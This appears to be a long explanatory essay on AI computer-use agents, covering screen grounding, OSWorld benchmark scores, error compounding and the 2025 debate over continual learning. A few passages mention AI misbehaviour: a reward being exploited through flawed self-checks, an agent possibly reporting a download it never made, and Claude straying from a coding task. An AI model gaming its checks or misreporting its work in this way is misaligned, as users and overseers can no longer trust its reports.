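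The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* compares this view to a flipbook, because the model sees separate pictures and can miss a notification that appears between them. A screenshot may also show a page that is still loading. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* identifies image size as another source of error, because the interface shrinks large screenshots before the model sees them. If a screen of 1920 × 1080 pixels becomes an image of 1280 × 720, a button at (1500, 90) appears at (1000, 60). The harness has to multiply the model's coordinates by 1.5, or the click will land 500 pixels too far to the left.

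Next, the model interprets the image. It may have to recognise, for example, that the page lists orders rather than invoices and that a banner covers part of the menu. An accessibility tree can help, but some programs don't provide a usable one, and the tree for a single screen can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Models can make basic mistakes when reading a screen. In OSWorld, Claude 3 Opus mistook column B of a spreadsheet for column C.

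The model then chooses an action, in this case opening the invoices. Choosing an action requires some knowledge of the software. One OSWorld agent without that knowledge tried GIMP menus at random to find the brightness control until it ran out of steps.

Grounding turns an instruction such as "click Invoices" into a screen position such as (1500, 90). Researchers test it separately by drawing a box around the correct target and checking whether the model's click falls inside, as *GUI-Libra* (2026) describes. A button 90 pixels wide and 30 high covers about 0.13% of a 1920 × 1080 screen, so there is little room for error. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed runs, mostly to learn why GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, had failed. More than 75% of the runs contained inaccurate clicks, even though the agent had often written a sensible plan.

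Drawing numbered boxes on the screenshot can make grounding easier, because the model only has to choose a number. In OSWorld, numbered boxes and a text list of the numbered elements raised GPT-4V's score from 5.26% with plain screenshots to 11.77%. It scored slightly higher, 12.17%, with a screenshot and the accessibility tree, perhaps because a spreadsheet has so many cells that the boxes clutter the image. *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) instead trained a model to move a visible cursor and look again before clicking. *GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) tested grounding with deliberately difficult instructions that depend on relations such as left and right, and none of 19 models got more than 32% right.

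The harness now carries out the click, but the page may have changed since the screenshot. A pop-up may have covered the button, or an advertisement may have loaded above it and pushed it down. The click then lands on something else, even though the coordinates were correct when the screenshot was taken.

Finally, the harness takes a new screenshot, which is the model's main evidence of whether the action worked. A slow page looks the same as a missed click, so the model may click again too soon and hit whatever has just appeared. If it doesn't check the screenshot, it may report that it has downloaded an invoice when it hasn't.

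Changes in screen layout made agents less reliable. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks that their agent completed about half the time, then moved or shrank the windows or opened irrelevant programs on top of them. Its success rate fell by 60% to 80%.

The balance of errors has since shifted. Among the 122 genuine failures that Dong and colleagues found across five benchmarks, poor planning and missed feedback outnumbered execution errors such as misclicks. These figures can't be compared directly with those from OSWorld, because the study counted only the earliest decisive mistake in each run.

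### Why training data was scarce

Language models learned to write from text that people had put online for other purposes, but few people publish a record of their clicks. A tutorial may explain which menu has the brightness setting, but it rarely includes a screenshot before every action and the exact position of the mouse. Xie and colleagues blame this lack of data for agents' weakness at tasks that people find easy, such as removing all the highlighting from a document.

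Records of real office work are even harder to get. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark with much longer tasks, notes that businesses rarely share complete workflows because they contain sensitive data or depend on private software. A recording of someone preparing the bakery's tax return would include its bank statements and suppliers' prices.

Researchers therefore made their own recordings. For *Mapping natural language commands to web elements*, Pasupat, Jiang and colleagues collected more than 50,000 commands, such as "click on the second article", and matched each to the right part of a web page. These examples are useful for grounding, but each covers only one action. Mind2Web, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), contains recordings of people completing about 2,000 whole tasks on 137 real websites. An agent can learn from such demonstrations by imitation, meaning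 it is trained to produce the action the person took on the same screen.

People who demonstrate a task mostly do it correctly, so an agent trained to imitate their recordings gets few examples of how to recover from a mistake. If it opens the wrong menu, it soon reaches a screen that no demonstration covered.

In practice environments, the agent makes those mistakes itself and learns from them through reinforcement learning, with a program scoring each attempt. Imitating people first helps the agent succeed often enough to learn from the scores. The 2022 mouse-and-keyboard study combined the two methods on MiniWoB++.

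The difficulty is producing enough realistic practice tasks. *SeeClick* (2024) notes that MiniWoB can yield billions of versions of its tasks through random variation, but they all take place on tiny web pages. OSWorld's tasks are far closer to office work, but each took nearly five hours to make. A faulty checking script also does more damage in training than in a test, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior the script rewards.

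### Anthropic's release in October 2024

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released computer use to developers as a public beta, in an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. Anthropic had trained the model to count the pixels from the edges of the screen to its target. The training used only a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. Anthropic wrote that its researchers were surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software.

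If that account is right, the shortage of screen data was less of an obstacle than it seemed, because a model with good general abilities needs less of it. Anthropic didn't publish how much training it used, so outsiders can't tell how much was enough.

Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) gives the model's OSWorld score from screenshots alone as 14.9%, against 7.8% for the next-best system. This comparison is more informative than one with GPT-4's earlier 12.24%, which relied on the accessibility tree. With up to 50 steps instead of 15, Claude completed 22%. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* breaks the results down by type of task:

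| Type of task | Claude, 15 steps | Claude, 50 steps | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 54.2% | 41.7% | 75.00% |
| Office programs | 7.7% | 17.9% | 71.79% |
| Browser, email and video | 16.7% | 24.4% | 70.51% |
| Code and image editing | 24.5% | 40.8% | 73.47% |
| Several programs together | 7.9% | 10.9% | 73.27% |
| All tasks | 14.9% | 22% | 72.36% |

The apparent fall on operating-system tasks may be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the 15-step result runs from 34.3% to 74.1%. Anthropic also improved the prompt for the 50-step test, so the extra steps may not explain the whole gain. The bakery's tax return is most like the tasks that combine several programs, on which Claude remained weakest.

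Scrolling, dragging and zooming were still difficult. While Anthropic was filming demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped one recording and lost the footage. In another, it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. When the programmer Simon Willison tried the model on the day of its release, it compiled and ran a small program and queried his blog's database through a web page, but failed at a Sudoku.

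### How small errors add up

Anthropic reported that early customers were trying tasks of dozens or even hundreds of steps. An agent can get almost every step of such a task right and still usually fail to complete it.

If each step succeeds independently with probability p and any error ruins the task, an agent completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it has about a 74% chance of completing 30 steps and a 4% chance of completing 318. These lengths are realistic. *OSWorld 2.0* reports an average of about 30 steps for the original OSWorld and 318 for its own tasks with one recent Claude model.

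Now suppose the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors. The chance of success becomes

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

If the agent corrects four out of five errors, one step in 500 leaves an uncorrected error, and the chance of completing 318 steps rises to 0.998³¹⁸, or about 53%.

| Steps with an unrepaired error | 15 steps | 30 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 46% | 21% | almost 0% |
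| 1 in 100 | 86% | 74% | 4% |
| 1 in 500 | 97% | 94% | 53% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 97% | 73% |

A modest improvement per step can therefore look like a sudden breakthrough on long tasks. Reducing unrepaired errors from one in 100 steps to one in 500 raises the success rate on 30-step tasks by about a quarter, but makes success on 318-step tasks thirteen times as likely. In this way, steady technical progress could abruptly change what the bakery's owner can delegate.

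Real errors don't follow the formula closely. They tend to cluster, because a wrong click may open a pop-up that leads to more wrong clicks. They also concentrate in certain tasks. Suppose an agent attempts many 318-step tasks, making no errors on half of them and erring on 2% of steps in the other half. It still gets 99% of steps right on average, but it completes about 50% of the tasks rather than the 4% given by the formula.

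Errors also vary in how much damage they do. Opening the wrong menu wastes a few seconds, but an email to the wrong supplier can't be unsent. Correcting errors takes steps, so a count of 318 may include failed attempts and corrections, and therefore overstate how many separate actions had to go right. A higher step limit can help an agent by leaving room for these corrections, as it seems to have helped Claude in 2024, even though longer runs fail more often under the simple formula.

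How often agents fix their errors therefore matters as much as how often they make them. The agents tested in *OSWorld 2.0* still spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing mistakes.

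## The case made in 2025 that both would be step-changes

In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel argued in an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that a major reason companies got so little ordinary work out of language models was that the models couldn't remember corrections from one day to the next, as people usually do. He treated computer use as a separate missing ability. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote detailed replies, and Patel extended his argument that December.

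### Why a capable model can be a poor employee

Patel had spent over 100 hours building small tools with language models for his podcast. The tools rewrote automatic transcripts to make them readable, picked out clips to post online and helped draft essays. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these jobs, even though short tasks with text as input and output ought to suit a language model. He still hired a person to rewrite the transcripts.

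Patel attributed people's usefulness less to raw intelligence than to how they build up context, examine their failures and find small improvements as they practice. His editors had become very good by noticing what appealed to the audience and to him. A model may start out better than an average person at many tasks, but it stays at that level. In his experience, rewriting a model's instructions produced nothing close to the improvement an employee makes.

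As an invented example, suppose each of a model's transcripts needs 30 minutes of correction. A new employee's first transcript needs 60 minutes, and each later one needs 10% less than the one before. From the eighth transcript on, the employee's work needs less correction than the model's. Over 50 transcripts, the employer spends 25 hours correcting the model's work and about 10 correcting the employee's. Over only five, the totals are two and a half hours for the model and about four for the employee. Patel's argument therefore applies to work that one employer needs repeatedly, and much less to one-off jobs.

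Patel compared using a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. In Patel's analogy, the teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel argued that no set of notes, however polished, would produce a saxophonist.

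The analogy is most convincing for skills that people struggle to put into words. The bakery's owner can write down the van rule in a sentence, but she may not be able to explain how she knows an invoice looks wrong. Patel didn't think fine-tuning solved this problem either, because his editors would never have become so good if he had needed to build a separate training environment for each part of their work.

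Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told Patel that white-collar tasks could probably be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled, because data on them is valuable and fairly easy to collect. Patel disagreed, estimating that less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away if progress stopped in June 2025. He expected that models would do many subtasks tolerably well without becoming usable employees. He gave no calculation for the figure, so it is best read as a judgement from his own experience.

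According to Transformer, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever later agreed with Patel that the missing ability was a major bottleneck, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed.

### Pooling what each copy learns

Patel's larger claim was that a model able to improve on the job might soon become a superintelligence, far more capable than any person, without further progress in algorithms. An AI company can run thousands of copies of one model at once. If each copy learned from its own work and the company combined the results, Patel argued, the model would in effect be learning every job in the world.

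Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a mechanism that the researcher Beren Millidge suggested to him. Specialised agents would do jobs, then bring what they had learned back to a central model, which would train on it in batches.

The obvious way for the copies to share what they learn is to combine the changes to their weights, but these changes can cancel out. Suppose the network with weights (1, 1) receives the input (1, 0), which represents the running costs of a van. One bakery's copy learns that the output should be 0, which changes its weights to (0, 1), while another bakery's copy learns that the output should be 2, which changes its weights to (2, 1). Averaging the two sets of weights gives (1, 1) again, so the merged model has learned neither rule. It could follow both rules only if its input also identified the bakery.

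The supplier could instead collect records of the work and train the central model on all of them together. That avoids the cancelling but requires customers to hand over their data, and some lessons are much easier to share than others:

| What the assistant learns at the bakery | Value to other customers | Difficulty of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| The tax office's web form logs users out after 15 minutes | High | Low |
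| Small bakeries often miss a certain deduction | High for bakeries | Moderate, because the evidence is in private accounts |
| The flour supplier gives this bakery a 12% discount | High for its competitors | Severe, because the lesson is itself the secret |
| This owner counts the van as 70% business | None, and it could mislead | No reason to share it |

Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* (2026) describes a hypothetical law firm whose model learns from every opinion, every transaction and every correction a partner makes to a junior lawyer's draft. Eventually the model would represent the judgement of the firm's best lawyers. The firm would have a duty to its clients to keep the model private and a commercial reason to keep it from rivals, and deleting names from the records would satisfy neither.

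Keeping each customer's lessons private also requires more storage. If the supplier keeps them in a separate low-rank adapter for each customer, with 0.4% as many weights as the model, the adapters of 250 customers take up as much space as the model.

By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training it takes about six. One training pass over the record of a job would therefore take only about three times as much computing as having the model read it. Current methods take far more. Patel writes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that with GRPO, an RL algorithm, a model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task. At 500 attempts, learning a job takes at least 500 times as much computing as doing it once. Shared among 100,000 customers, this adds 0.5% to the computing each of them needs for one job. If only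 one bakery needs the lesson, it has to be worth all of that computing to that bakery alone.

Pooling thus works best for general skills, but Patel also wrote in December that people underrate how much company-specific skill most jobs require. If he is right, continual learning is worth more to each employer, though less of what one copy learns is useful to the others.

Patel also came to expect diminishing returns from adding copies. The first 1,000 copies working as consultants would learn a great deal, the next 1,000 less, and the millionth might learn nothing important that the others had missed. Patel suggested that the gains might follow a power law. For example, if the error rate fell in proportion to n^(−0.3), where n is the number of copies, 1,000 copies would have about 13% of a single copy's error rate, 2,000 would have 10%, and a million would have 1.6%. The second thousand copies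 would add little, but a supplier with a thousand times as many copies as its rival would still have an eighth of its rival's error rate.

Even so, he no longer expected the first company with continual learning to pull far ahead of its competitors. He thought the company's first version would be partial, and that competitors would learn how to build their own by using it. He pointed out that earlier supposed advantages, such as data from more users, had done little to reduce competition.

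### What computer use would add

Computer use could let an agent finish whole jobs, such as the tax return in Patel's June essay, because the agent can use software that has no programming interface. Someone who still has to fetch some of the invoices herself can't hand over the whole return.

Suppose the return takes 40 hours, including eight on websites built only for people. If an assistant does everything else perfectly, the owner still has eight hours of work per return, so she can prepare at most five returns in the time that one used to take. Halving the website work raises the limit to ten, and eliminating it removes that limit. Automating the last few hours of a job therefore increases output more than automating the first few, which is one way steady progress in computer use could produce a sudden gain for users.

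Counting hours also understates the burden on the owner. If the assistant needs her to fetch something 20 times during the week, she has to be available 20 times, even if each errand takes only a few minutes.

The benefit of computer use shrinks as more software gets a programming interface. It should last longest among small suppliers and old office programs, whose owners have little reason to build an interface.

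### Greenblatt's reply: a difference of degree

Greenblatt replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that he agreed with much of the essay, including Patel's doubt that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress. But he rejected the idea that reinforcement learning (RL) is different in kind from human learning. He suggested that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly, either because a colleague tells them or because they judge the result themselves, and then adjust. A model could use RL to learn from the same two signals.

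Greenblatt thought this worked poorly in 2025 because models were worse than people at self-verification and sample efficiency, though both were improving. Self-verification is a model's ability to judge its own work reliably, even when training rewards it for exploiting flaws in that judgement. Sample efficiency is how much it learns from each experience.

Self-verification gets harder as a model gets better, so an assistant that learns from its own judgement needs a check that improves along with its work. Suppose the bakery's assistant makes 10 errors in 100 entries, and its self-check catches 80% of errors but also flags 5% of correct entries. On average, the check flags eight real errors and 4.5 correct entries, so 36% of the corrections the assistant learns from are wrong. Once the assistant makes only two errors per 100 entries, the same check flags 1.6 real errors and 4.9 correct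 entries, so about 75% of the corrections are wrong.

Patel later quantified the gap in sample efficiency. A person hears and reads perhaps 200 million tokens by adulthood, whereas developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. The comparison is rough because it covers everything a model learns in training, and because a model can pick up the van rule from one sentence while that sentence is in its context window. Still, it shows why a customer who can give only a few corrections may experience a difference of degree as a difference of kind.

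Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected AI developers to soon use 10²⁷ in a single training run, more than 3,000 times as many. A model that learned as efficiently as the best people, with as much computing as a brain uses, would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. He concluded that models would either continue to learn less efficiently than people or need more computing for each thing they learned. In the second case, Patel's pooled superintelligence might arrive more slowly.

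Greenblatt also doubted that learning was usually what held models back. In programming, as of June 2025, they couldn't match a person given three hours, typically because they were poor agents or got confused. Patel's podcast tasks might be an exception, but Greenblatt thought fine-tuning with a little RL would probably solve the problem there. Nobody had yet turned that approach into an easy-to-use product.

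If he was right about the order, continual learning would have added little in 2025, because a model that loses track of a task in the second hour cannot build up months of experience to learn from. It would add more as agents improved. His view also makes it less likely that continual learning will arrive suddenly, since self-verification and sample efficiency can both improve gradually.

### Mowshowitz's reply: useful without it

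In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that continual learning was unsolved but denied that AI's economic effects depended on solving it. He argued that even if models stayed near their 2025 level, companies would find better ways to use them and rebuild their work around what the models could do. He quoted a writer named Rohit, who similarly asked whether transformative results need humanlike labour or only a different workflow.

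Mowshowitz attributed much of Patel's trouble to a "Skill Issue". He argued that if a few paragraphs of Patel's writing taught a model his style, Patel could collect good examples and supply them at the start of every session. If Claude Code kept undoing an improvement, a comment in the code could explain why to keep it, though Mowshowitz didn't know whether this worked yet. He also thought the saxophone analogy was too pessimistic, because a user can give a model far longer notes than any student could read, and can retry from exactly the same starting state as often as necessary.

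Employers also spend far more on training people than Patel's comparison suggests. Many new employees don't earn back their cost for years, and an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and a residency. Few companies had spent a comparable amount adapting a model to one job. Mowshowitz expected companies to start if general progress stalled. He also cited an estimate from Anthropic's Claude Opus model that people spend one hour learning for every two they work, but it deserves little weight because a model produced it.

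On computer use, Patel worried that a model might work for hours before anyone could score the result. Mowshowitz answered that almost any such job breaks into short parts that a person or another model can check. A developer can train an agent separately on clicking buttons, finding menus and filling in forms. An agent preparing a tax return can also ask the taxpayer about anything strange, as accountants do. Mowshowitz added that human accountants do not set an especially high standard, since a prestigious firm once forgot to include city tax on his return.

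This works well for the mechanical parts of the bakery's return, but less well for the van's fuel bills, which only the owner can judge. She will have to keep checking those if the agent doesn't learn from her answers.

Other readers questioned whether Patel's experience was typical. Mowshowitz quotes Matt Reardon's complaint that people overestimate how hard it is to automate work they know well. Mowshowitz thinks Patel performs at the 99th percentile, while most white-collar hours go to less distinctive work. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site cited Claude Code as a precedent, arguing that without such tools, an observer might have concluded that models were of little use for programming, when they only lacked the surrounding software.

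The two men disagree less than they seem to. Patel's figure is about jobs, while Mowshowitz was writing about overall impact and acknowledged that "transformational" has no agreed definition. If 20% of white-collar jobs disappeared, Patel's estimate would be correct, and most people would call the result transformative.

### The December essay: why train skills in advance?

By December 2025 Patel had begun citing new evidence, which was that AI companies were paying for environments that teach models office skills before release. Patel argued that this spending contradicted forecasts that AGI was close, because the training was pointless if models would soon learn on the job, and AGI was not imminent if they wouldn't.

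He illustrated the problem with a conversation over dinner. A biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a standard image classification problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed what makes a person worth hiring. Each laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and hers doesn't need to build a training programme for every small task she does.

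One reply was that teaching a skill once during training is more efficient than teaching it separately to every customer's copy of the model. Patel accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but not for skills specific to one company. He was also unconvinced that developers could first automate AI research and leave the resulting systems to solve continual learning. An automated researcher would not need to know how to make PowerPoint slides, so he took the companies' investment in such skills as a sign that they weren't relying on that plan.

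His dilemma is too strict. A company that expects continual learning in three years can still profit from better spreadsheet skills in the meantime. A reader commenting on the podcast's site proposed that the training might even help produce continual learning, because a model that practices in enough varied environments might learn how to learn. GPT-3's in-context learning, which came out of broad training on text, is a partial precedent. The spending on this training is better evidence of what models lacked in 2025 than of how long the gap would last.

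Patel also rejected slow adoption as an explanation for AI's limited economic effect. Borrowing a comparison from the researcher Steven Byrnes, he argued that AI systems with human abilities should fit into an economy quickly, as skilled immigrants do. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and Patel put AI companies' revenue at about one ten-thousandth of a comparable sum. The gap suggests that models couldn't replace most employees. But revenue is an imperfect measure of the work models do, because competition can push the price of a task far below what a person would charge.

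### A score of zero for long-term memory

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) appeared to quantify Patel's complaint. They defined AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Following a standard theory of human intelligence, they divided this into ten abilities worth 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero on long-term memory storage.

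That ability has three parts: associating new pieces of information (4%), remembering the gist of events and stories (3%), and exact recall (3%). In one test, the model reads a 3,000-word story and answers questions about it after "48 hours' worth of experiences". In another, a user states a preference, such as always using the Oxford comma, and after a week's worth of experiences, checks whether the model follows it without a reminder. The evaluator must start a new session before asking and switch off external tools such as internet search.

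These rules almost guarantee a score of zero, because a model with fixed weights and an empty context window has no record of the story, however capable it is. The score therefore confirms that GPT-4 and GPT-5 kept nothing by themselves between sessions, but it doesn't measure how well a model works with saved notes. Hendrycks and colleagues regard retrieval from a database as a workaround that hides the missing memory, though an employer might not care how the assistant remembered the van rule, as long as it did.

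The human standard is also uneven. One item requires the model to recall a list of 10 to 20 words with at least 90% accuracy after 48 hours, which most well-educated adults would probably fail without rehearsing. The definition describes tasks that people grade by hand, so two graders can give the same model different scores. This matters little when a model scores zero on every part, but it would matter for a model that remembered some things and forgot others.

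Weighting the abilities equally is also a problem because a model could score 90% overall with no long-term memory, which Hendrycks and colleagues say would leave it with a kind of amnesia. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether such a system could count as generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with averages that don't let strengths make up for weaknesses. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and then takes a root. It is about 58% for GPT-5's other nine abilities, but 0% once the zero for long-term memory is included. The same test results can therefore put GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI or nowhere near it, depending on the average used. Neither figure measures how much work the model can take over, and Hendrycks and colleagues say their score doesn't directly predict automation.

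Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, was optimistic that the gap could be closed. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) judged that continual learning was the only missing ability that needed a breakthrough. They expected that a breakthrough as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024 would be enough.

Under the definition, GPT-5 also showed weaknesses relevant to computer use. It earned 4 of a possible 10 percentage points for visual processing, and none on a speed test that involves moving a mouse pointer. Khoja and Hiscott noted that models interpret screenshots less well than ordinary photographs, but expected normal research to fix this. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, while people average 88.9%.

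## Computer-use scores since 2025: from two-minute tasks to workflows of hours

The best agents now score higher than people on OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark of short desktop tasks. Claude completed 22% of the tasks in October 2024, compared with a human baseline of 72.36%. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% by June 2026, an average gain of about three percentage points a month. Agents still do much worse on work that takes hours and on Apple's operating systems.

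### What the 83.5% measures

The 2024 and 2026 scores come from slightly different tests. Opus 4.8's score is for OSWorld-Verified, a revised edition that the benchmark's makers released in July 2025, whereas the human baseline comes from the original tasks. Repairing faulty tasks probably helps people as well as agents, so the students who set the baseline, who were all new to the software, might have scored higher on the revised edition.

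The 83.5% is probably Anthropic's own figure, since *OSWorld 2.0* cites the company's announcement of the model as its source. Developers can choose the prompt, harness and settings that suit their model best, so a developer's own score is weaker evidence than a comparison in which an outside group runs every model under published rules.

### How often the scoring is wrong

The audit by Dong and colleagues overturned ten of 57 recorded OSWorld failures. If the same share of Opus 4.8's recorded failures were wrong, its true score would be roughly three points higher than 83.5%. Because the sample is so small, the correction could be anywhere from about one and a half to five points. It might be larger still for a strong agent, because impossible tasks make up more of the remaining failures as genuine failures disappear. The audit didn't cover runs wrongly accepted as successes, which would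 lower the corrected score.

Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 recorded failures across five benchmarks and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. On WebArena, the script rejected an agent that had correctly identified which five of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. On AssistantBench, whose questions require the live web, some agents failed because a search engine was down or a page required proof that the visitor was human. WorkArena's scripts check the records in a business database, and the reviewers overturned none of its 24 sampled verdicts.

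Deciding which verdicts are wrong also takes judgement. Two AI models and two groups of people reviewed the same 104 runs, which included all the cases on which the models disagreed. The share of verdicts they called wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. GPT-5.5 identified 14 wrongly rejected solutions with screenshots and eight without.

Errors of this size matter when two agents are a few points apart. They can't account for a rise from 22% to 83.5%.

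### Workflows of an hour or more

The larger limitation of OSWorld is that its median task takes a person about two minutes. In June 2026 its developers released a successor with 108 much longer workflows, such as filing an expense claim, rebuilding a machine part from an engineering drawing and editing a video to match a tutorial. Two annotators estimated how long each task would take a skilled person, giving a range such as 10 to 30 minutes. The median of their combined estimates is about 1.6 hours.

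The researchers built 31 websites for these tasks, including stand-ins for email, banking and team chat, and filled them with consistent records. For example, the amount on a hotel receipt matches a charge in the bank account. In some tasks, a new message arrives partway through and changes what the agent has to do. In others, essential information is missing, and the agent should ask a simulated user, which is a language model given certain facts.

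Each task has 27 checkpoints on average. Programs check most of them by inspecting the finished files and records. A language model judges the rest, such as whether an email suits its purpose, and those checkpoints make up 11.53% of the total score. In a validation test, the model's judgments matched people's on 98.5% of its checkpoints.

A percentage for this benchmark means little unless the metric is named, because results can be reported in two ways. Binary completion counts only the tasks on which the agent met every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint met. An agent that finishes one of four reports perfectly and never starts the others would score 25% on both measures. An agent that meets 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on each of the four reports would score 0% on binary completion and 96% on the partial score.

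These were the results in *OSWorld 2.0*, with a limit of 500 steps. "Batched" means the agent could send several actions at once before looking at the screen again. The last column is the cost of an attempt divided by the completion rate.

| Model | Actions per task | Binary completion | Partial score | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 482 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.4 | $351 |
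| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 597 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.6 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 150 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.5 | $196 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, single | 191 | 18.5% | 49.3% | $76.1 | $411 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single | 318 | 13.9% | 49.1% | $35.8 | $258 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single | 253 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.3 | $269 |
| MiniMax M3, single | 327 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.4 | $52 |
| Kimi 2.6, single | 179 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.6 | $143 |
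| Qwen 3.7-Plus, single | 174 | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.8 | $136 |

A completed task has a partial score of 100%, so we can calculate how far an agent got on the others. For Opus 4.8 with batched actions, completed tasks contribute 20.6 points to the partial score. The other 34.2 points come from the remaining 79.4% of tasks, an average of 43% each. The same calculation gives 42% for GPT-5.5. The two agents got about equally far on unfinished tasks, and Opus 4.8 did better because it finished more tasks. Its lead is about eight tasks out of 108, so a second run could change it noticeably.

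The harness mattered almost as much as the choice of model. Batching actions raised Opus 4.7's completion rate by 4.3 points, while switching to Opus 4.8 without batching raised it by 4.6. The harnesses also differed between companies. The Claude models used Anthropic's computer-use tool, and the others wrote short programs to move the mouse and type.

The number of actions depends on the agent as well as the task. Opus 4.7 averaged 318 with single actions, while Opus 4.8 needed 191 under the same rule. A calculation of how errors build up over 318 steps therefore applies to Opus 4.7, and a better agent may take fewer steps and have fewer chances to go wrong.

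With batching, Opus 4.8 cost more than twice as much per attempt as Opus 4.7 and scored 2.4 points higher on completion. At an assumed wage of $40 an hour, a person would cost $64 for a task of median length, slightly less than one attempt by Opus 4.8, which failed four times out of five. MiniMax M3 had by far the lowest cost per completed task, but it failed about 21 times for every success, and someone would have to check which attempts had succeeded.

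### Long tasks, and easy ones

*OSWorld 2.0* breaks down binary completion by estimated human time for four models. Opus 4.8 is not among them.

| Estimated human time | Tasks | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
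| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the four models completed any of the 17 longest tasks. For a single model, that result would still be compatible with a true success rate as high as 16%. The failure of all four is stronger evidence of a low success rate, although they attempted the same tasks and may have failed for the same reasons.

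The decline looks slower than a steady accumulation of errors would produce. If errors arrived at a constant rate, GPT-5.5's 24% success rate on the shortest tasks would fall to about 0.3% on tasks four times as long, but it completed 16.7% of the tasks that take people around two hours. Something other than length therefore decided most of the outcomes between the first group and the third.

Agents also struggle with many tasks that people find easy. Of the tasks a skilled person can finish within half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the agents, meaning that five models averaged a partial score above 70%. Another 44.4% were hard, with an average below 30%. In one booking task, a promotional window drifts across the page. A person closes it without thinking, but the close button has moved by the time an agent's click arrives.

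This limits what can be inferred from METR's time horizons, which come largely from software tasks. An agent that can handle two hours of programming may still be unable to do twenty minutes of work on a website.

### A reimbursement claim in 493 steps

One task resembles the bakery's tax return. The user has attended a conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants the agent to claim the registration fee, flights and accommodation. The reimbursement policy is already open in a word processor. The receipts are in the user's email, the charges are in a bank account, and the agent must file the claim on an expense website.

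In the run that *OSWorld 2.0* describes, the agent starts by reading the policy. By the ninth step it has found the account codes for conference airfare (10120) and subsistence (10148). It couldn't have guessed these codes, and it needs them for the form nearly 300 steps later.

The agent then reads the receipts. One is for four nights in Menlo Park and lists $1,846.00 for the room, $260.61 for service and $247.38 in taxes. The agent has to use the total, $2,353.99, and ignore the other three amounts. Tests with invented receipts often leave out such distracting details.

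The form also requires an employee number and a cost centre, which are not in the instruction or the emails. The user mentioned an earlier expense report, and at step 139 the agent opens it and finds both. At step 249 it filters the bank account for travel and gets four charges, two for flights and two for accommodation, which it checks against the receipts.

The policy also requires supporting documents, so the agent writes a short program, rather than working through the screen, to assemble three Word files from the screenshots it has collected. It fills in five expense lines, attaches the files, selects an approver and submits the claim at step 492.

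The claim earned a partial score of 0.76 because the agent made small errors in the location for the daily allowance and a few images were missing from the attachments. Under binary scoring, the run counts the same as one in which the agent did nothing.

Neither number quite measures how useful the result is to the user. If someone pointed out the two faults, correcting them might take ten minutes, a small part of the time the whole job would take. But to find them without help, the user has to check the claim against the policy, the receipts and the bank account, which is much of the work they had hoped to avoid. The bakery's owner would have the same problem with a tax return that was three-quarters right.

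### Why the agents left work unfinished

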